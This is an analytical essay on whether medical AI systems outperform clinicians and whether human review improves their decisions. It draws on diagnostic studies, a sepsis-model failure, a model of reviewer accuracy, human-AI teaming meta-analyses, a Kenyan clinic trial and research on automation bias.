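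*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine that tabulates the main studies, reports that MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of the 311 cases that physicians also attempted, compared with 78.1% for the physicians. Some news reports give MIRA's accuracy as 88.9%, which covers all of its cases. The ten physicians worked in internal medicine, radiology and the treatment of blood diseases and cancer. MIRA also requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, compared with the physicians' 38.3%.

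Oddly, either side could skip about half of the relevant procedures and still usually get the diagnosis right. One likely explanation is that every case had one of only eight diagnoses. A real emergency department sees hundreds, and a patient with none of the eight would be a much harder test.

The latest study of AMIE, Google's conversational system, appeared in Nature in the same week and is mainly about treatment. Actors played patients over several visits in 100 scenarios, typing their answers. AMIE and a group of 21 primary care physicians both managed these patients, with access to clinical guidelines. Specialists judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the primary care physicians' plans, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. Earlier studies had tested AMIE's diagnoses. In one with 159 scenarios, its first choice was right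 78% of the time, compared with 66% for 20 primary care physicians. In another, which let patients send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, the right diagnosis was among AMIE's top three in 80% of cases and among the physicians' top three in 68%.

The physicians in these studies had to interview patients by text chat, which most of them never do at work, whereas language models always work through text. Part of the gap therefore reflects the physicians' unfamiliarity with the format, and none of the studies shows how large that part is. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release from the journal, reports that MIRA and AMIE perform at least as well as physicians. However, The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports that the experts behind both systems say the systems are not ready for real medicine.

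The largest gap comes from Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The program directs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue over them and choose the next medical test. Microsoft first described it in 2025, and Science published a peer-reviewed study of it on 22 October 2026. The evaluation uses 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or a machine starts with a short summary and must ask for everything else, and another language model reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. In the original version, a language model also scored the final diagnosis against the published one, using a rubric that physicians had written.

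MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the cases and generalist physicians 36.1%, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Critics of the earlier results complained that the doctors had worked without books or the internet. The new study partly addresses that objection. According to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, the 36% is for physicians who could use textbooks and online resources, while those without them scored about 22%. Access to references raised the doctors' score by more than half, but it remained far below MAI-DxO's.

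The physicians in Microsoft's test were still generalists, facing the kind of case for which a generalist would normally call a specialist. McDuff and colleagues found in 2025 that 20 internal medicine physicians, given ten guesses per case on 302 cases from the same journal, named the right diagnosis only 44.4% of the time. So having to ask for each finding does not fully explain the physicians' low scores in Microsoft's test.

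### Skin lesions and experienced dermatologists

Dermatology gives the clearest recent case of experts still outperforming learned systems. Anriot and colleagues (2026), in JAMA Dermatology, compared three learned systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 standardised cases from an international test of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lit magnifier. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the physicians took the test between March 2023 and August 2025. They chose one of nine categories for each lesion, so nobody had to judge whether a written answer was close enough.

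Physicians with more than ten years of experience were right 74.2% of the time, according to the study's abstract on cancer.fr (2026). The best system, an image-only version of a model called PanDerm, reached 72.2%. It did better than physicians with less than three years of experience and about as well as those with three to ten. A version that combined several kinds of data scored 66.3%, and an older type of image-reading network scored 56.7%.

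The experts beat PanDerm by only two percentage points, and the average physician, at 65.9%, did worse than PanDerm. Whether the machine outperformed clinicians in this study therefore depends on which clinicians one means. A patient who can see a dermatologist with 15 years' experience has little reason to prefer PanDerm, but one whose only option is a doctor in their first year of training might prefer it.

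Whether a lesion is cancer may matter more to a patient than which of the nine categories it belongs to. PanDerm had the best balanced accuracy on this question, at 0.82, and a specificity of 94%, according to Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so these figures imply a sensitivity of about 70%. The system would therefore miss roughly three cancers in ten, which is not obvious from the balanced accuracy alone. The physicians raised more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, which is sensible when a biopsy is a minor procedure and a missed melanoma can kill. PanDerm's makers could shift its threshold to do the same, so the fault is more in how the system was set than in its ability to detect cancer.

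### Why a test score may not carry over to patients

The size of the machine's lead varies enormously between these studies, and the cases seem to have a lot to do with it.

| Test | Machine | Clinicians | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, difficult published cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | +47 |
| MAI-DxO, cases from an emergency database | 80.3% | 46.8% | +34 |
| o1, random emergency patients at triage | 67.1% | 52.7% (average of two) | +14 |
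| MIRA, emergency patients with one of eight diagnoses | 87.8% | 78.1% | +10 |
| o1, the same emergency patients at admission | 81.6% | 74.3% (average of two) | +7 |
| PanDerm, skin lesions, all physicians | 72.2% | 65.9% | +6 |
| PanDerm, skin lesions, experts only | 72.2% | 74.2% | −2 |

The models, doctors and scoring all differ from row to row, so we cannot tell from the table what causes the pattern. But there is good reason to expect published cases to favour the machine. The New England Journal of Medicine chooses cases with surprising diagnoses that can be worked out from the clues. A doctor who has learned over 20 years that a cough is usually just a cough is at a disadvantage on such cases. A machine that readily names rare diseases would do well on them, but it could send many ordinary patients for tests they do not need. MAI-DxO does take the estimated cost of tests into account,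 but its savings are also simulated.

Published cases could also favour a model that had been trained on them. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's results on 143 cases from before and after its training cutoff. The model named the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of its score.

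A second problem is that clinicians prepare the inputs. In the Boston study, o1 read text that nurses and doctors had written after looking at the patient, deciding what to ask and noting what seemed important. Its accuracy rose from 67.1% at triage to 81.6% at admission largely because people had spent those hours collecting information. "Machine alone" in such a study means that the machine reasons without help about what people have found. If a hospital removed those people, something else would have to collect the information, and the 81.6% figure would be little guide to how well that would work.

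The studies of MIRA and AMIE come closer to testing this, since these systems ask their own questions. But the words of MIRA's simulated patient came from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, when they usually know the diagnosis. A doctor who knows that a patient had appendicitis will record that the pain moved to the lower right side, and may leave out the sore knee that the patient kept mentioning. Real patients forget their medicines, bring up the important symptom as they are leaving, or use "dizzy" to mean three different things.

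The tests also leave out what a clinician can see, hear or feel. A triage nurse, for example, can notice that a man is grey and sweating before he speaks. Brodeur and colleagues note that their text-only comparison excluded medical images and a patient's level of distress, and they cite evidence that current models reason less well about such inputs. Leaving these out handicaps doctors, who rely on them at work, more than a language model that never had them. As in the broken-leg example, a doctor in the clinic would know something that the machine does not.

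The study conditions may also bias the comparison against the machine. None of these studies set out to test doctors at the end of a night shift with other patients waiting. If fatigue or workload makes clinicians worse at diagnosis, a comparison with doctors who can concentrate on one written case at a time understates the machine's advantage on such a shift. Nobody has measured both biases in the same hospital, so their net effect is unknown.

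Most of this evidence doesn't apply to the radiologist reading the head scan. The Boston study and Microsoft's test concern reasoning from written findings, and the image studies concern skin photographs, heart tracings and dermoscopy. A language model may turn a good radiology report into the right diagnosis, but a person or another program still has to find the bleed on the scan.

Even a true gain in accuracy may not help patients, as Ranji objected to the JAMA essay. In the Boston figures, for example, o1 had the right diagnosis at triage for nine more patients than the better physician, but by admission the physician had nearly caught up. For those patients, the machine's advantage was mostly an earlier diagnosis. A few hours could save the life of someone with a torn aorta, but would only spare someone with gout some discomfort.

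Treatment often does not depend on the exact diagnosis either. Most adults with sudden chest pain get a heart tracing and a blood test whether the doctor ranks a heart attack first or third among the possible diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues likewise acknowledge that emergency department decisions are largely about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, so they call their experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials that follow patients forward in time.

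Ranji's objection also applies to clinicians. If better diagnosis does not improve outcomes in some task, then a physician's diagnostic skill does not improve them either, and the cheaper diagnostician is preferable. The objection weakens the claim that automation will save lives more than the claim that it would do no harm, which is all that someone who wants to cut costs needs to show. Either claim requires evidence about patient outcomes.

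### How a machine's errors differ from a tired clinician's

The harm done by a reader's errors depends on how often they happen and on whether a second reader would catch them. If two radiologists each miss 20% of bleeds, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of bleeds will escape both. In practice, the benefit of a second radiologist is smaller, because some bleeds are hard for everyone to see. Now suppose that two hospitals use the same image-reading software, which misses 10% of bleeds. If one hospital sends its scans to the other for a second automated reading, the software will miss the same 10% again, so the second reading gives no benefit.

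A tired radiologist who misses a bleed tonight may catch a similar one tomorrow, but software with a blind spot repeats the same error in every hospital that uses it. Doctors also have systematic blind spots, especially when they trained at the same school, but one doctor's blind spots affect fewer patients than those of software used in 300 hospitals.

Machine errors can also change with the patients. A learned system learns whatever patterns predicted the answer in its training data, and some of those patterns reflect one hospital's habits rather than the disease. The standard example is a model that scored hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It came from Epic, whose medical record software many American hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Wong and colleagues published an independent test in 2021, in *External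 Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

A study of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model for predicting sepsis. Given a randomly chosen patient with sepsis and another without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic's documents had reported 76% to 83%. At the score that triggered an alert, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

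Clinicians at Michigan recognised most of the sepsis cases themselves. Of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, Epic's model caught only 183 in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time. A later analysis from the same university suggested that the model worked best after doctors had already begun to act on their suspicions, presumably because its inputs included the tests and treatments they ordered. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to fit it to their own patients' data before using it.

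The sepsis model is old, much simpler than a language model, and advised doctors rather than replacing them, but it is still a useful warning about evidence from the developer or from a single place. MIRA's cases came from a database built from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston teaching hospital where Brodeur and colleagues ran their study, so two of the most impressive results of 2026 on real emergency cases rest on patients from one hospital. A clinic in rural Kenya, or even rural Massachusetts, sees different diseases, keeps different notes and offers fewer tests.

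A language model can present a mistaken diagnosis in the same fluent, well-organised prose as a correct one. A tired doctor may also be wrong and sure of it, but she often hesitates, writes "query bleed" or asks a colleague, which gives others a reason to look again. Part of the trouble seems to be that knowing medicine is different from handling uncertainty. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes 750 questions about how much a new, perhaps conflicting, piece of information should change a diagnosis or treatment. It warns that a system with near-perfect results on multiple-choice exams may still do poorly on these.

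The same comment gives results from NOHARM, a test built from 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Specialists rated the possible actions for benefit and harm, and the researchers collected recommendations from 31 language models. The advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. The models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on existing tests of AI ability and medical knowledge, so a hospital that chose the model with the best scores might not get the safest one.

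One advantage of repeated errors is that someone can fix them everywhere at once. If 300 hospitals pooled their results and found that the software kept missing bleeds near the back of the skull, its makers could correct the fault for all of them. Errors caused by radiologists' fatigue can't be corrected this way. But the hospitals would first have to learn which patients the software had wrongly cleared. Until then, each would see only a few unexplained misses.

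## When a human reviewer makes a machine's decisions better or worse

A clinician's review could improve a machine's answers even if the machine outperforms her. The third premise of the case for automation is that such review does no good on balance and may do harm. Whether that is true in a given clinic depends on how accurate the machine is, how often she corrects its errors and how often she changes its right answers to wrong ones.

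### How much a reviewer has to catch

Let a be the machine's accuracy, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output, and s the chance that she spoils a right one. The machine and reviewer together get a case right if the machine was right and she left its answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and she corrected it:

team accuracy = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Review helps only when the errors she fixes outnumber the right answers she spoils, which means that

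c/s > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs the machine gives for each wrong one. A machine with 80% accuracy gives four, so its reviewer must be more than four times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. This threshold rises to 19 times at 95% accuracy and 999 times at the 99.9% in Emanuel's example.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 3% of right ones, which makes c/s about 13. The table shows the effect of her review on 1,000 cases from machines of different accuracy.

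| Machine's accuracy | Errors she fixes | Right answers she spoils | Team accuracy | Harm ratio needed for review to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% | 0.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.2% | 1.425 |
| 99% | 4 | 29.7 | 96.4% | 7.4 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 30.0 | 96.9% | 75 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row, but she improves the 80% machine's results by more than five points and makes the 95% machine's slightly worse. She starts to do harm once the machine's accuracy passes about 93%. The team still gets more accurate as the machine does, but only up to 97%, because she would spoil 3% of even a perfect machine's answers.

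*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* found a similar limit in a simulation. Experienced clinicians working on simple cases rarely deferred to the AI. If their own accuracy was 70% or lower, no AI, however accurate, could bring the team's error rate below 10%.

The last column of the table allows for some errors being more harmful than others. With the 95% machine, the reviewer removes 20 errors and introduces 28.5, so review is still worthwhile if a corrected error is more than 1.425 times (28.5/20) as harmful as an introduced one. A hospital that considers a missed bleed ten times as bad as a false alarm would keep her even with a 99% machine, provided that she corrects misses and introduces only false alarms. But if she tends to dismiss faint bleeds that the software has correctly marked, she introduces the more harmful kind of error,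 and review does more damage than it would if all errors were equally bad.

### Blind spots in common

A careful reviewer can still have a low c if she and the software tend to make the same errors. Suppose that the radiologist, reading alone, would be right on 90% of 1,000 scans and the software on 95%. If their errors are unrelated, she would misread only about 5 of the 50 scans that the software gets wrong, so she could in principle correct the other 45. If they both struggle with the same faint bleeds, she might misread 30 of the 50. She could then correct at most 20, for a c of 0.40.

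She also has to know when to override the software. If she replaced every output with her own reading, she would correct those 45 errors but change 95 right answers to wrong ones, and the team would be 90% accurate, the same as she is alone. If she never overrode the software, the team would be 95% accurate, the same as the software. For the team to be more accurate than either alone, she has to override the software mainly when she is right and it is wrong.

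Researchers call that result complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no property, determined by comparing the team's errors with those of the person alone and the AI alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work warning against assuming complementarity just because a person and a model work together. It should have a concrete source, such as access to different information. A radiologist who knows that the patient fell and takes blood thinners has such a source, but one who has only the same image as the software may not.

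The value of c also depends on the kind of question, and is likely to be lower for open-ended questions than for yes-or-no ones. If the question is whether a scan shows a bleed, anyone who overrides a wrong answer gives the right one. But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis for a patient with chest pain may replace it with another wrong diagnosis.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how much doctors' errors overlap with a machine's. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. In a random selection, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran hidden from the doctor, so the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without its influence.

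When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could not see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could see it. The difference suggests that some doctors followed bad advice, though it was not statistically significant. The 38.8% also means that doctors would have made more than a third of the assistant's errors anyway. Doctors who saw the suggestion corrected at most 44% of its errors, and fewer if some of their other answers were wrong in a different way.

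The assistant still helped overall. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But the doctors without it could not look anything up, so the gain is larger than it would be in an ordinary clinic. The paper lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its authors' affiliations.

Other research is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that people and AI systems make systematically different mistakes on written cases, and that groups of several people and several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses. This is good evidence that clinicians know things that machines do not, but weaker evidence for review by one doctor, who brings only her own knowledge and may change her mind after seeing the machine's answer.

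### What the pooled experiments found

The JAMA essay's main evidence for the third premise is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. More than 95% of the combinations had a human in the loop, who made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

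On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. They did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI therefore usually helped people, but using the stronger of the two alone would have worked better.

That average combines two opposite results. When the AI alone was better than people alone, adding a person made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

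They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks a/(1 − a) was 2.7, so to improve on the AI's accuracy, participants had to be more than 2.7 times as likely to fix an error as to change a right answer to a wrong one. On birds they easily exceeded this ratio. The AI made 27 errors in every 100 images, and accuracy rose by 17 points, so they must have fixed at least 63% of its errors. On hotel reviews they fell short of the ratio, although the AI was no more accurate than on birds.

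For tasks where AI already outperforms physicians, these results support the essay more strongly than the meta-analysis's overall average does, but they have limits. Many participants were students or online workers, though Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic. The experiments also ended before most of the research on medical language models. Emanuel and his co-authors dismissed a different meta-analysis for using outdated models, yet the models in this one are mostly older still. They could reply that how people use advice changes more slowly than the models do, which is plausible but needs testing.

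Liu and colleagues looked only at clinical work, using data from 52 studies, according to HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025). Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working alone, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, reports that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. The record is worse in at least one area outside medicine, matching photographs of faces. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses earlier experiments in which people with an AI's help never exceeded the AI's own accuracy at this task.

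Much of the medical literature gives a more favourable impression because it tests an easier claim, that clinicians do better with AI than without it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that about 86% reported favourable results. But of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 can show that a clinician should use the AI, but not whether adding a clinician gives better results than the AI alone.

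The pooled experiments may also have put their participants at a disadvantage. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis had any chance to learn. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case. In the typical study, participants did about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and had no way to discover which of the AI's answers to distrust.

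The teams did slightly better than the stronger party alone when they received feedback, by 0.12 standard deviations, and worse when they didn't, by 0.17. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was tentative. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. Teams with feedback then did better by 0.30, though the range of uncertainty included a loss, and teams without it did clearly worse, by 0.31. No experiment had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain these results.

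The reanalysis weakens the claim that human review must make a better machine's decisions worse, but it offers little support for review as hospitals practise it. Participants in these experiments received immediate feedback. A radiologist who overrules the software at five in the morning may not learn whether she was right for days, if ever, and Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning. Learning also need not produce complementarity. In three studies with suitable data, participants learned to go along with an AI that was better than they were when they had informative signals about it. That would raise the team's accuracy towards the machine's, but not above it.

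### Physicians working with a language model

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases. Physicians with conventional resources scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The result became standard evidence for the third premise, because access to a model that scored much higher than the physicians barely improved their scores.

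The physicians in the trial had a chatbot that they could question, well or badly, or ignore. This was not strictly a test of review, because they were not given a finished answer to approve. Graders used a 19-point scale that gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps, so the scores are not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. A language model can gain points on this scale by writing out supporting details that a busy physician would leave out.

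In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better way of combining physician and AI would help. They instructed GPT-4 to form its own view of a case, compare it with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise both views. The 70 physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they answered before seeing its view, compared with 75% for conventional resources.

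So the poor result in 2024 was not inevitable, even with a model from the same family. The assisted physicians still did not beat the AI alone. The paper reports the AI's score as 87% in one place and 90% in another, and the difference between it and the assisted physicians' score was not statistically significant. Because the AI's score came from only 30 responses, the trial could not rule out that physicians' involvement lowered or raised the score by a few points.

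Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice, the advice raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. The physicians' answers also influenced the AI. When it saw the physician's answers first, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. An AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses is less useful as a second opinion, because it is less independent and more likely to miss what the physician missed.

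Physicians can still add something that a model lacks. Lam and colleagues, in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025, tested five models and a group of resident physicians on 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The residents improved after seeing the list of diagnoses from the best model, OpenAI's o1. The models also named the right diagnosis first more often when the researchers gave them the residents' pooled lists.

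This suggests that weaker clinicians can still improve a stronger machine's decisions. But only pooling several physicians' lists helped reliably. A single physician's list sometimes helped a model and sometimes made it worse, and a hospital that keeps one doctor in the loop has only that one list.

All of these studies used written cases and models that newer ones have since surpassed. If a newer model has a higher a, its reviewer needs a higher ratio of c to s to improve its decisions. These trials cannot show whether physicians' c and s would also change.

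### Clinics in Kenya

The Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against the JAMA essay took place in working clinics and measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care company. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor, provide much of the care there. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool called AI Consult, and 9,691 patients took part.

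AI Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes during patient visits. It showed green if all was well, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whose clinical officer suspected a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and she heard the whoosh of a heart defect.

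Experts who read 2,000 of the visit records found that officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and also wrote better treatment plans. Some of this improvement may be in note-taking rather than care, because the tool pointed out gaps in the notes and the experts judged what the notes contained. Correct antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure did not detectably improve.

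Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the AI while the adjusted odds were lower, partly because some clinics had many more patients in one group. Neither result is good evidence that the AI helped or harmed patients.

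Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

In the trial, clinical officers made the decisions while the machine checked them. No group of patients had the machine alone, so the trial does not test the third premise directly, but it did record how officers responded to the machine's advice in real clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, followed it partly in 573, and rejected it in 232.

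These totals imply that the officers rejected at least 150 pieces of advice that the experts rated as safe and appropriate, even if they also rejected all 82 that the experts did not rate that way. Rejecting good advice doesn't always lead to bad care, since another treatment may be acceptable, and an officer may know something that isn't in the notes. Still, the experts considered the officers' responses to the alerts unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. If the advice had instead been decisions for the officers to approve, their review would probably have made those decisions worse.

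An earlier study at Penda suggests that training can change this. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across nearly 40,000 visits. They initially ignored over 35% of critical warnings, so managers coached them and tracked the alerts they ignored. Following the alerts might have prevented two patient deaths during the study. Penda and OpenAI ran this study themselves. In the later trial, nobody gave officers extra incentives to use the advice.

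### When the JAMA essay's claim holds

None of the systems in the diagnostic comparisons came close to the 99.9% in Emanuel's example, which makes review look almost hopeless. In the Boston emergency department, o1's list contained the right diagnosis for 67.1% of patients at triage, so a/(1 − a), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, is about 2. For MAI-DxO's 83.2% on difficult published cases, it is about 5. A reviewer who fixed 30% of the errors of a machine with 67% accuracy and spoiled 10% of its right answers would still raise the overall accuracy.

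Volunteers who judged hotel reviews were 55% accurate on their own, and they made the results worse when they worked with an AI that was 73% accurate. That gap in accuracy is similar to the one between the physicians and o1 at triage. Because physicians reviewing a diagnosis differ from volunteers judging hotel reviews, the comparison shows only that human review is not guaranteed to help when a machine's accuracy is mediocre.

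The essay's claim is most likely to hold when the machine is clearly better than the reviewer, both have the same information, and the reviewer rarely learns who was right. Written diagnostic cases meet these conditions, and the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues is the best medical example. The trial by Everett and colleagues shows that a better arrangement can recover most of the lost accuracy. Even then, the physicians were at best not clearly worse than the machine, so the result is a weak reason to require a physician for every case if accuracy is the only concern.

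The claim is least likely to hold where the clinician is the better reader, as experienced dermatologists were with skin lesions, or can see something the machine cannot. A doctor at the bedside can correct the machine using what she notices in the patient, which experiments on written cases don't allow. Head scans may be another exception. Strong and colleagues cite a study in which AI for detecting bleeding in the skull worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists, and the essay itself exempts radiology.

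None of these trials let a machine decide for real patients and randomly assigned some of its decisions to a clinician for review. A hospital could estimate c and s itself by storing the software's output before the radiologist sees it, recording her changes, and later finding out which patients had a bleed. It would need many scans, because software that is 95% accurate makes only about 50 errors in 1,000 scans, and a difference between 20 corrections and 28 spoiled answers could easily be chance.

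## Why reviewers miss machine errors and reject correct advice

A hospital can measure c, the rate at which its reviewers fix wrong outputs, and s, the rate at which they change right ones to wrong ones, without knowing what causes either. The causes matter because training or better staffing can help with some, while others get worse as the machine improves.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, operators lose skill and lose track of the situation as the machine does more of the work. This leaves them least ready to act in the emergencies they are there to handle.

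### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output despite having information that should have led the reviewer to reject it. Checking takes effort, and an answer already on the screen draws attention to the evidence that fits it. A doctor who reads the machine's diagnosis of pneumonia before meeting the patient may notice the cough and fever but pay less attention to the swollen leg that suggests a blood clot.

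Qazi and colleagues tested for this bias in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

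Every physician in the trial had AI advice, so the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore reflect the benefit of right advice rather than harm from wrong advice. But wrong advice can also make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy from their baseline to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

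Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and the first ten were always right, to win the radiologists' trust, so these figures are poor estimates of how often radiologists would follow a real product's errors.

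In ordinary care, clinicians seem to resist more often. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of software that reads heart tracings. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the error led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. That is a serious failure, but clinicians still rejected the wrong reading about three times out of four.

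Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad advice from a colleague has the same effect. They may well be right, and the Pakistani trial cannot rule this out, because nobody in it received wrong advice from a person. If so, the problem lies in how people use advice in general, and "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name. But this does not help the case for human review. A doctor who tends to defer to any confident second opinion will also defer to the software's. She probably asks colleagues about only a few difficult patients a week, whereas the software can offer an opinion on every patient.

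### Giving good advice too little weight

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. This is called algorithm aversion, whether or not the reviewer dislikes machines.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probability of each disease. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. Participants moved their own estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough.

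Giving the AI's advice too little weight cannot be the whole explanation. A radiologist who moves a third of the way towards better advice should still do slightly better than one who gets no advice. Agarwal and colleagues show in their model that underweighting alone never makes advice harmful. Advice can do harm when the radiologist also treats the AI's opinion and her own as independent evidence, although both come from the same image.

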